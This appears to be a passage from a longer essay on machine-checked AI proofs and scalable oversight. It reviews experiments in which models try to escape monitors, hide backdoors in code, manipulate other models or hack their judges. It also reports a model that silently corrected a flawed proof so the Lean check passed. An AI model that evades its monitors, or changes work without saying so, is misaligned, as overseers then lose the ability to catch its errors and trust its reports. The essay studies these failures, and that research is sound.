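Lean is a *proof assistant*, a programming language in which people or AI models write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from the basic axioms. The kernel rejects any proof with a gap, however the proof was produced, so a model can guess wildly and fail thousands of times. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, like other software, but that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and two versions are unlikely to share a bug.

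The kernel cannot tell whether a theorem means what its author intended. For example, the twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, as 11 and 13 do. Suppose someone formalizes it like this:

For every number *n*, there are primes *p* and *q*, both greater than *n*, with |*p* − *q*| ≤ 2.

The author forgot to require that *p* and *q* be different. A model can therefore choose the same prime for both and use Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept the proof, and the theorem is true, but it has nothing to do with twin primes.

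In January 2026, a user of the Lean community's forum posted a short formal "disproof" of the existence of smooth solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations (*Zulip Chat Archive*, 2026). It seems to have exploited a faulty statement of this famous problem. Someone who understands the mathematics still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) announced that an unreleased model had found such a flow. About 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find the proof, and GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model, took another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version. The proof allows a smooth outside force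 to act on the fluid, which the official problem permits, so it does not settle whether a flow can break down without one.

The Lean code compiled, and mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the theorem was correct. They found the 166-page paper much less useful. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper "is not written for humans" and complained that it doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones.

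The paper also differs from the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that some results stated in the paper are stronger than the corresponding Lean theorems. One lemma in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem uses a different calculation and is weaker because it needs *m* + 5 derivatives. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a substantially different argument.

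In a simpler example, Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, while the polynomial equals 1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, and the code compiled. Anyone who saw only the successful check might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

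Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But people will try to learn from the paper, and the Lean check does not verify the paper's argument, though it makes any fault in that argument easier to miss because the theorem has been certified.

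### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation of the model on about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing.

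OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, correcting proofs, claims and hypotheses, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit.

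OpenAI had formalized the main results of 300 of the remaining 719 manuscripts, about 42 per cent, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which relays reporting by The Verge. In August, it published only ten results and supplied a Lean proof for each, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). The share of work checked fell as the volume grew, much as it did in code review.

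Outside mathematicians have mostly offered first impressions. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. Seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the unformalized proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Nobody seems to have published a count of the manuscripts outsiders have confirmed.

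The 17 manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or revised in those first days make up 2.4 per cent of the release. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers by human mathematicians. The AI flagged errors in five, possibly including one of his own, and he confirmed all five. That rate is higher, but he was looking for mistakes in every paper he chose, whereas hardly anyone had read most of OpenAI's manuscripts. The two rates are therefore weak evidence of which authors are more reliable.

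The release included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays the Financial Times, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result had simplified his work, but he did not know whether anyone understood the proof. The proof had also not passed verification at the time of the report. If it turns out to be wrong, any results Kim builds on it may fail too.

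### The case for checking without understanding

The best argument that oversight does not require understanding comes from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

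A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems. The communities confirmed four things:

1. Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is correct, as experts in Lean and number theory had already established.
2. Alpöge's code compiles, which dozens of people had reported.
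3. The theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. Several separately written proof checkers accept the proof.

One checker needed about 3 minutes and another about 28, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*.

People had to understand what the hypothesis says, but not why it is true. On this view, extraction is unnecessary for oversight wherever such a check exists. Mathematicians could lose the ability to prove deep theorems and still reject every false proof. Unlike the trained expert in the Go example, the check also doesn't get worse as the AI improves, because a sound kernel rejects an invalid proof however capable the system that wrote it. The kernel isn't subject to automation bias or to lapses of attention during long proofs.

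This argument is powerful and, for the Riemann hypothesis, hard to fault. The alternative would be to ask human referees to read a proof that no person could finish. The argument also shows that people can oversee a system far better than they are at proving theorems, provided that they can state the theorem and a trusted program can check the proof.

### Where the check runs out

The Riemann hypothesis was unusually easy to state because mathematicians have studied it for 167 years and its formal version was in Mathlib before Alpöge's proof. When a model invents new objects and proves theorems about them, people have no older statement to compare with. Infobae reports that some mathematicians suspect OpenAI's model posed some of the October problems itself, because they were so specific or went against expert opinion. Someone has to read the definitions behind such a theorem and check for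 missing conditions. If mathematicians learn to do that by proving things, as seems likely, never-skilling would eventually weaken the part of the check that depends on people.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no algorithm can faithfully translate every mathematical text from ordinary language into formal language, because resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a problem that no program can solve. A competent reader or a good model could still translate a particular statement correctly.

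Formalization can also be laborious. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reports that an OpenAI model's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The conjecture concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The Lean version was so long mainly because the argument used a deep result that nobody had yet added to the library. This obstacle should shrink as the library grows and as models take over the translation; formalizing the Navier–Stokes proof took only 17 hours.

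Lean cannot check whether a result is new. In October 2025, OpenAI claimed that a model had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains an archive of Erdős's problems, knew the literature well enough to point out within days that the model had found solutions already in print (Mentat, *The redemption proof*, 2026). The claim would have been false even if every proof had passed Lean.

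Outside mathematics, the larger difficulty is that people often cannot write down what they want a system to get right. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) points out that the Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as perfectly smooth, while real fluids consist of molecules, so the breakdown proved for the equations has no immediate practical consequences. Similarly, the battery chemist could have a perfect proof that a simulation predicts high conductivity and still need to ask whether the simulation resembles her material. A radiologist has no formal definition of cancer that applies to the pixels of a mammogram. Chemists and doctors can test a prediction later, by making the compound or following the patient, but the results may take months or come too late.

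### Understanding as the aim

The Fields medallist William Thurston argued in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding, and that proofs are one way to do this. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, which made many mathematicians uneasy. Thurston thought this unease came from wanting to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

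He recalled that in the 1970s he proved a series of major results about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, and that within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject. He blamed this partly on papers that outsiders found forbidding, and partly on a sense that he was solving the field's main problems and leaving little credit for anyone else. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put far more effort into explaining his ideas so that others could use them. This is one man's recollection, but it describes a field losing experts partly because correct results arrived faster than others could absorb them.

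Mathematicians reacted to the AI proofs of 2026 in similar terms. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and another Fields medallist, told NPR that the Navier–Stokes problem was never only about the answer: "it was about the human understanding behind it". According to 72news.ru, Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London told the Financial Times that mathematicians build structures and try to understand them, and that knowing why matters as much as knowing what. CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'*, written by a mathematician of 45 years, partly blames the profession for the trouble. It argues that over the past century mathematicians came to value solving a problem above understanding the solution, and an AI can now supply solutions. It calls for them to shift towards "digesting" machine proofs.

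Michael Douglas of Harvard was more enthusiastic, saying the October release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics, Infobae reports. A defender of checking can also reply that Thurston was describing what makes mathematics worth doing, not what makes it safe to rely on. That seems right for a theorem with a familiar statement. For oversight, understanding matters because it produces people like Bloom and people who can tell whether an unfamiliar definition makes sense.

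### How long digestion takes

A machine proof is an unusually good starting point for extracting knowledge from a model. Every step of a complete Lean proof is correct, and the proof is already outside the model, so nobody has to search the activations for it. People only have to work out the ideas and explain them, but they have lagged far behind.

| Result | Finding the proof | Machine check | Human explanation |
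|---|---|---|---|
| Euler equations with a force (Buckmaster and Alpöge) | Most of a year | Complete by 22 August | Hurried papers 16 days later |
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | 88 hours | 17 hours, including formalization | Experts had learned little after two weeks |
| 372 families of results (OpenAI) | About 3 hours of computing per result | 42% of main results | Mathematicians expect it to take years |
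| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | About six weeks | Within a day of release | No paper at the time of release |

The first row best shows the work involved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge worked with AI models on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Buckmaster called the first proof a model gave them "the most horrendous I have ever read". Scientific American reports that they had a Lean-verified result with a barely readable explanation and began working through the mathematics step by step. They published early after rumours of their work reached OpenAI, and Buckmaster apologized for one of their three papers, calling it "AI slop". He told NPR that the introduction at least contained all the key ideas. So in 16 days, two specialists who had directed the search themselves had got part of the way to a readable explanation.

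The October release would take far longer at a similar pace. If a specialist needed a month for each family, all 372 would take one person 31 years. At three hours per family, the model would have used about 1,100 hours of computing, not counting failed attempts. The month is a guess, and mathematicians can divide the work and ignore results that don't matter. But they first have to find out which ones matter, and even the guide to the abstracts is about 40 pages long, according to Infobae. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families. It has promised to fund workshops on the results, and people edited at least one of the write-ups to make it readable.

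AI can help with the reading too. Bastounis and colleagues had already identified the Navier–Stokes lemma that worried them when they asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in it. The model found the extra derivative in 3 minutes and 24 seconds. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, got a less useful answer when she asked an earlier OpenAI model about one of the prominent October results. She writes in The Conversation's *Matematicalipse”?* that it dismissed the result as a serious hallucination. A reader who cannot follow the manuscript has no good way to decide which of the two models to believe.

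The Riemann proof is the hardest to understand. Alpöge said his work with Claude had produced more than 250,000 pages and that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering much of the surrounding mathematics, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Reading that much would take 50 years at 20 pages a day and 250 working days a year, so nobody is likely to try. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that researchers are instead trying to turn the code into shorter explanations, and that a much more concise proof may exist. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers awarding its million-dollar prize for a solution.

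## Experiments with overseers weaker than the system

A proof checker stays reliable however capable the system is, but most fields have nothing like one. Overseers in those fields have to judge the work of a system that is better at the task than they are. AI safety researchers call this problem *scalable oversight*. Researchers have studied it by having weaker AI models oversee stronger ones, and by giving people AI assistants and counting how many errors the people still catch.

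### Elo ratings and the capability gap

The *capability gap* is how much better a system is at a task than the people or tools checking it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured it with the Elo ratings familiar from chess and Go. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If the stronger side's rating is *D* points higher, the weaker side's chance of winning is

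*P* = 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

With no gap, each side wins half the time. With a 400-point gap, the weaker side wins one time in 11, or about 9 per cent. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds against it by ten, so with an 800-point gap it wins about 1 per cent of the time.

Engels and colleagues had up to 14 language models play four games. In each, a *Guard* plays the overseer and a *Houdini* tries to get past it.

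- **Mafia.** Five villagers, the Guards, talk and vote to find the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- **Debate.** Two Houdinis defend opposite answers to a question for three rounds, and the Guard decides which answer is right.
- **Backdoor Code.** A Houdini hides a fault in a working program, and the Guard judges whether the program contains one.
- **Wargames.** In a role-play, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates and decides whether it escaped.

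The team used the results between every pair of models to calculate two ratings for each model in each game, one for overseeing and one for evading. They then compared these with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers, which they used as a measure of general capability.

They expected skill at a game to follow a line with three parts. It is flat while a model is too weak to play at all. It then rises with general capability, *g*, from some threshold *g*₁:

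skill = *E*₁ + *α*(*g* − *g*₁),

where *E*₁ is the skill of the weakest players and *α* is the number of points of skill that a model gains for each point of general capability. Finally the line is flat again, because perfect play leaves nothing to improve, as in tic-tac-toe. A simple counting game with a known winning strategy produced roughly this pattern.

### Why the success rates differ

The table shows how each skill changed with general capability, and the team's estimate of how often oversight would succeed when the Houdini's general capability is 400 points higher than the Guard's.

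| Game | Skill at evading | Skill at overseeing | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Roughly constant | Rises | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises | Rises faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises steeply | Barely rises | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Roughly constant | Rises | 9.4% |

The estimated success rate for debate is only 1.7 points better than guessing, since a judge who tossed a coin would succeed 50 per cent of the time. Debate looks far safer than the other three games, but a player acting at random almost never wins those.

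The rates also depend on how the two skills compare at equal capability, and on how quickly each improves. In Backdoor Code, the Guards started with the advantage, but the Houdinis improved faster. Stronger models produced more working backdoors, but these were no more likely to escape notice than working backdoors from weaker models, so the Houdinis did not become better at deception. In Wargames, only the Guards improved, so their low success rate must come from starting well behind. Wargames also depends on what the narrator considers a plausible story, and it tests role-played escapes, which are very different from real ones.

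The success rates are extrapolations, because the strongest and weakest models were only 274 points apart on Chatbot Arena and no Guard in the study faced a Houdini 400 points above it. The 400 points also measure general capability, so the 9 per cent from the Elo formula does not apply to them directly. For example, in a game where evading improves by two points for every point of general capability, those 400 points would add 800 to the Houdini's rating.

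### Chains of overseers

The estimates also assume the best possible chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, that model checks a stronger one still, and so on up to the system people want to oversee.

A simplified version of the mathematics shows when this helps. Suppose both skills rise by one point for each point of general capability, and that a Guard has an advantage of *A* points over a Houdini of equal capability. If a chain covers a total gap of *G* points in *n* equal steps, the rating difference at each step is *G*/*n* − *A*. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of success is

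*P* = [1/(1 + 10^((*G*/*n* − *A*)/400))]ⁿ.

If overseers have a 200-point advantage at equal capability but the system is 500 points more capable, a single overseer succeeds 15 per cent of the time, a chain of two 18 per cent and a chain of three 16 per cent. The chain barely helps because adding steps makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail. With an advantage of 1,500 points and a capability gap of 2,000, a single overseer succeeds 5 per cent of the time and a chain of ten more than 99 per cent. If overseers have no advantage at equal capability, a single step is best. Chains therefore work well for tasks where checking is much easier than evading, and add little elsewhere.

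The formula assumes that the steps are independent, which Engels and colleagues acknowledge may not be true in practice. Models tend to make the same mistakes, so a fault that one model overlooks may get past the next one too. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that panels of model judges gained little from majority voting because the judges shared mistakes.

Oversight also has to keep succeeding. If a single failure meant permanent loss of control, a 1 per cent chance of failure each month would leave a 50 per cent chance of keeping control for 69 months.

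All the overseers in these games were models, so applying the results to people is an inference. A person's general capability changes little from year to year, so the gap between people and AI systems would grow by about as much as the systems improve. People also have resources that these Guards did not, such as weeks to investigate or a laboratory to test a claim. The games provide better evidence that oversight gets harder as the gap grows than they do about how hard it will be for a human expert.

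More recent experiments suggest that a weak overseer can still help. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), a *warden* model watched for manipulation while one model tried to persuade another. The manipulator succeeded 34.7 per cent of the time with no warden, 13.5 per cent with a warden no more capable than the target, and 10.8 per cent with one as capable as the manipulator. The weak warden therefore reduced the success rate by nearly nine-tenths as much as the strong one did, though some wardens also interfered with harmless conversations.

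The effort an overseer puts into checking may also matter. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), models supervised AI agents as they worked and intervened when something seemed to be going wrong. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, shared the lead with Gemini 3.8 Flash. They wrote 8,660 and 5,906 tokens of output at each checkpoint, respectively, while GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 1,008 at its highest setting and prevented less damage. A comparison of five supervisors only weakly suggests that time spent checking can partly make up for lower capability. The result recalls the software company whose reviewers had less and less time for each change.

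### The case for letting AI carry oversight

As the gap between system and overseer grows, many AI safety researchers would give the overseer an AI assistant rather than teach people what the system knows. They argue that an assistant can improve as fast as the system does, which a human expert cannot. If the assistant finds and explains an error, the person only has to recognize that the explanation is right, which should take much less knowledge than finding the error alone. On this view, extracting the system's knowledge and teaching it to people would be a slow way to produce overseers who are soon out of date.

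Debate is the best-known version of this idea. Geoffrey Irving and others proposed in 2018 having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, with a human or a weaker model as the judge. Each side has a reason to expose the other's errors, so the judge can rely on the debaters to find them.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development that most people know little about, such as mirror life. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Participants who instead heard from a single AI adviser defending one answer did not improve (51.3 per cent before, 48.8 after).

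The improvement is less impressive than it sounds. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief, and the debate group began 8.7 points below the 50 per cent that guessing would produce. If the debate had only made people unsure enough to guess, it would still have produced just over half of the actual gain. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 judges being right afterwards, a result that guessing could also produce. Groups that combined their judgements by weighted voting did better, improving from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

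Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they had learned to a related question. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, which they describe as a transferable benefit, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 1.0). This part of the study came closest to teaching a domain. If a debate corrects one answer without helping the person with the next, it would have to be repeated for every decision.

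Models were less consistent judges. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, though the fall could be due to chance. In earlier experiments reviewed by Carro and colleagues, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but without that advantage it did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. Some of debate's apparent value may therefore have come from debaters quoting the text to the judge.

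### Critics that look for errors

In a simpler arrangement, one model answers and another criticizes the answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming and logic problems whose answers a computer can check. A weaker model judged whether each answer was correct, after hearing either from only the model that wrote it or from a critic as well. The last column gives the critic's effect on the judge's score, which runs from 0 to 100 and weights performance on correct and incorrect answers equally.

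| Stronger model and judge | Stronger model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B (code) | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B (code) | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash (logic) | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 (logic) | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

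The gap in problem-solving ability does not predict the gain. The first and third pairs have almost the same gap, about nine points, but the critic helped only the first. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of accepting or summarizing them. With only five pairs, they present this as a hypothesis.

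Where the critic helped, the judge accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones as before. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument had no measurable effect. One independent critique takes far fewer resources than a debate, and a busy human reviewer could plausibly read it.

Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models also reported flaws that did not exist. The same work found that larger models are better critics but also produce answers that are harder to criticize. Whether oversight can rely on AI depends largely on whether models' skill as critics grows faster than the difficulty of criticizing their answers, much as success in the four games depended on the slopes for Guards and Houdinis.

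### People, AI and both together

*Human–AI complementarity* is the gain from combining people and AI systems that make different mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested it on 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini model. People and an AI fact-checker judged whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62 per cent and the human raters' majority verdict otherwise.

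This applied to 280 sentences, or 14.6 per cent. People judged about 71.3 per cent of them correctly, and the AI about 60.5 per cent. Using people's verdicts instead of the AI's on these sentences raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points (0.146 × 10.8), from 87.7 to 89.3 per cent. When raters could also see search results and quotations that the AI had found, the combined accuracy was 91.3 per cent.

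Rishub Jain also led two later studies of more varied tasks, including spotting deception. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items and compared them with newer models' answers. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of an ideal referee who picks the right answer whenever either the people or the model gave it.

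| Study | People alone | AI alone | Both, combined by confidence | Ideal referee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% | Not reported |
| Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | About 78% |
| Shi and colleagues | 62.5% | 65.3% | No gain on average | 78.0% |

All the figures for people are majority verdicts of several raters. The table shows that people know things the AI does not, but researchers can rarely tell when to listen to them. The AI's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right in Jain's study, but no better than chance on Xu's deception tasks. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and raters, and even the best rule for each scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

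Shi and colleagues also chose tasks on which models scored below 70 per cent, because neither people nor models can contribute much where the other is nearly perfect. But an organization is most likely to leave an AI unsupervised on tasks the AI has almost mastered.

### When people have an assistant

An organization can give people the AI's help before they decide, instead of combining separate judgements. Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of help on the sentences about which the AI was least confident. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better where it was right and significantly worse where it was wrong. Showing the evidence without the AI's conclusions was the only form of help that raised accuracy where the AI was right (from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent) without lowering it where the AI was wrong (61.5 to 64.0 per cent).

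Shi and colleagues provide the clearest measure of what assistance does to oversight. In one condition, people saw up to three possible answers from the AI in random order, each with a short rationale. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5 to 61.7 per cent, but their errors moved. For every 1,000 items, the results come to roughly this:

| | Without help | With suggested answers |
|---|---|---|
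| AI errors caught, out of 347 | 127 | 71 |
| Correct AI answers rejected, out of 653 | 155 | 107 |

The same thing happened to the invented expert in the Go example, who trained with an AI, but these were real people who had only received help. The correlation between their errors and the AI's, calculated with the formula from that example, rose from about 0.39 to about 0.62. The errors of the two AI models in the study had a correlation of 0.60, so people with the assistant were about as useful for catching the AI's errors as a second AI of similar accuracy would have been.

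A different method, in which the AI split each task into parts and let people edit its answers, had a similar effect. The share of AI errors that people caught fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent, but overall accuracy rose by two points, so a company that tracked only accuracy would have missed the decline.

The comparison between conditions was not randomized, so other differences may have contributed to this result. The team also scored AI answers from separate runs of the models, which weakens the result further because the assistant's suggestions did not always match the answers in the table. But Xu and colleagues found a milder form of the same pattern. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. Doctors who received wrong advice erred in the same direction.

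Assistants can therefore cause the over-reliance that oversight is supposed to correct. Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's might prevent this, and so might showing them only evidence. In Jain's study, however, the benefit of evidence did not last. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, who had practised in the meantime, the raters' unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate.

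Practice may also explain part of the earlier success. The experiment that produced the 91.3 per cent figure was open to people who had already taken part. When practised raters later worked without help, combining their verdicts with the AI's gave 90.3 per cent, halfway between the two earlier figures.

### Someone must judge the assistant

Defenders of extraction can reply that an assistant only shifts the problem, because somebody still has to decide whether a critic that reports an error is right. In the two pairs of models where Elasky and colleagues found no benefit, the judge models checked the answers much less often when a critic was involved, which is a form of automation bias. Carro and colleagues describe *judge hacking*, in which debaters learn to exploit a judge's biases, and report that this has happened when researchers trained debaters to persuade a weaker model.

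Supporters of chains reply that people need to trust only the first assistant, which can be weak enough for them to test thoroughly and which they can then use to check a stronger one. But testing it requires problems with answers known to be correct, and in most fields those answers come from experts. Jain and colleagues expect such answers to become harder to collect as systems improve, and they suspect that some domains already lack a good way to get them. Even a chain that worked perfectly would depend on people who knew the field well enough to write the first assistant's test problems and grade its answers.

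A second AI model could also judge the assistant. In Shi's study, though, an ideal referee choosing between two AI models would have reached 74.9 per cent, while one choosing between a model and untrained people would have reached 78 or 79 per cent. People were more useful than a second model, despite being less accurate, because their mistakes differed more from the first model's. Xu and colleagues saw one reason for this in their data, where people in some tasks recognized warning signs from everyday fraud, while the AI was better at finding sabotage buried in routine technical work.

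This argument supports independent human judgement, and only indirectly supports deep knowledge of a field. The raters in all three complementarity studies were members of the public recruited online. Xu's raters answered 44 per cent of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, and the AI answered 68 per cent correctly. Experts might catch far more of the AI's errors, or they might use the same textbook reasoning as the AI and share more of its mistakes. None of these studies compared experts with lay people, with and without an assistant, so they cannot show how much domain knowledge adds when people have an assistant.

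Some human contributions will remain whatever that comparison shows. Jain and colleagues argue that people have to say what they want from an AI system, particularly in situations nobody has faced before, and that a capable system might deliberately mislead its overseers. Detecting a misleading technical claim may take far more technical knowledge than stating a preference. If models also become harder to interpret as they surpass human ability, as Olah expected, inspecting the assistant's internals will be a less reliable way to check its honesty.

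Knowledge also helps only if someone applies it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes the ability to oversee, which includes expertise, staff and monitoring tools, from the oversight an organization actually carries out. A company may have all of these and still skip the checks because they take time or money. An assistant that makes checking faster or less expensive would help even if it taught people nothing.

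Even a check that takes little effort needs a competent judge. Suppose an assistant tells the battery chemist that a predicted conductivity is too high because the simulation handles the forces between atoms badly, and the system that made the prediction disagrees. She can look at the approximation, recall similar materials and decide which measurement would settle the question. Someone without her knowledge could only choose between two confident claims.

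## What the cases have in common and how much oversight is left

No study has tested all four steps of the argument for extraction in the same people, so the table combines results from different groups. It marks each step as shown, contradicted, untested or unclear. A step is unclear if studies disagree or the effect could be due to chance.

| Case | Extracted | Learned | Retained | Used to catch errors |
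|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Shown | Shown in four grandmasters, without a control group | Untested | Untested |
| Go | Shown, from the programs' moves | Shown | Shown, while players keep playing | Contradicted: experts missed KataGo's weakness |
| Language models | Shown in part, mostly for familiar ideas | Untested for machine-only knowledge | Untested | Untested |
| Medicine | Untested | Untested | Unclear: detection fell in one study and held up in two | Contradicted: readers missed more cancers with the AI |
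| Software | Shown: models can explain their code | Contradicted on average: assistant users learned less | Untested | Untested |
| Mathematics | Shown for proofs, rarely for the ideas behind them | Untested | Untested | Shown, but by a proof checker |
| Weaker overseers | Shown in part, through debate and criticism | Unclear: little sign of transfer to a related question | Untested | Unclear: critics helped some AI judges, while suggested answers misled people |

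Researchers mostly tested memory and vigilance in people other than those who had learned something from a system. Grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts, but nobody retested them a month later or asked them to find its mistakes. Radiologists faced an AI's mistakes with knowledge from their ordinary training, because nobody had taught them what the software had learned. Their results are good evidence that knowing a field may not be enough to catch a system's errors, but weaker evidence about whether knowledge extracted from the system would help, since that knowledge might include the system's typical faults.

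Go comes closest to a complete test. Professionals learned from the programs and played better for years, but they still chose their own moves, so the AI never took over their work. They also overlooked KataGo's weakness to ring attacks.

### Why the results differ

Being able to check whether an answer is right helps people in two ways. In mathematics it can replace understanding, because a proof checker rejects a false proof even when no human can follow it. In chess and Go it also helps people learn, since players can try an idea against the program and see whether it works. Doctors usually get no such correction when they overlook an adenoma.

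Having time to deliberate also matters. The grandmasters had hours for a few dozen puzzles, while reviewers at the software company had about twice as many changes to handle as before. But time only helps people who have a reason to doubt the system. Go players had years to examine KataGo's judgements and mostly assumed the program was right.

Go players probably kept what they had learned because they continued to practice. Practice does not guarantee the same result elsewhere. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they did almost half of their examinations without AI. Unlike a Go player, who has to find every move, a doctor can complete an examination without noticing that they missed something.

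Software differs most clearly from the other cases in its volume of output, because the AI itself creates more work to review. Mathematics began to have the same problem when OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts at once.

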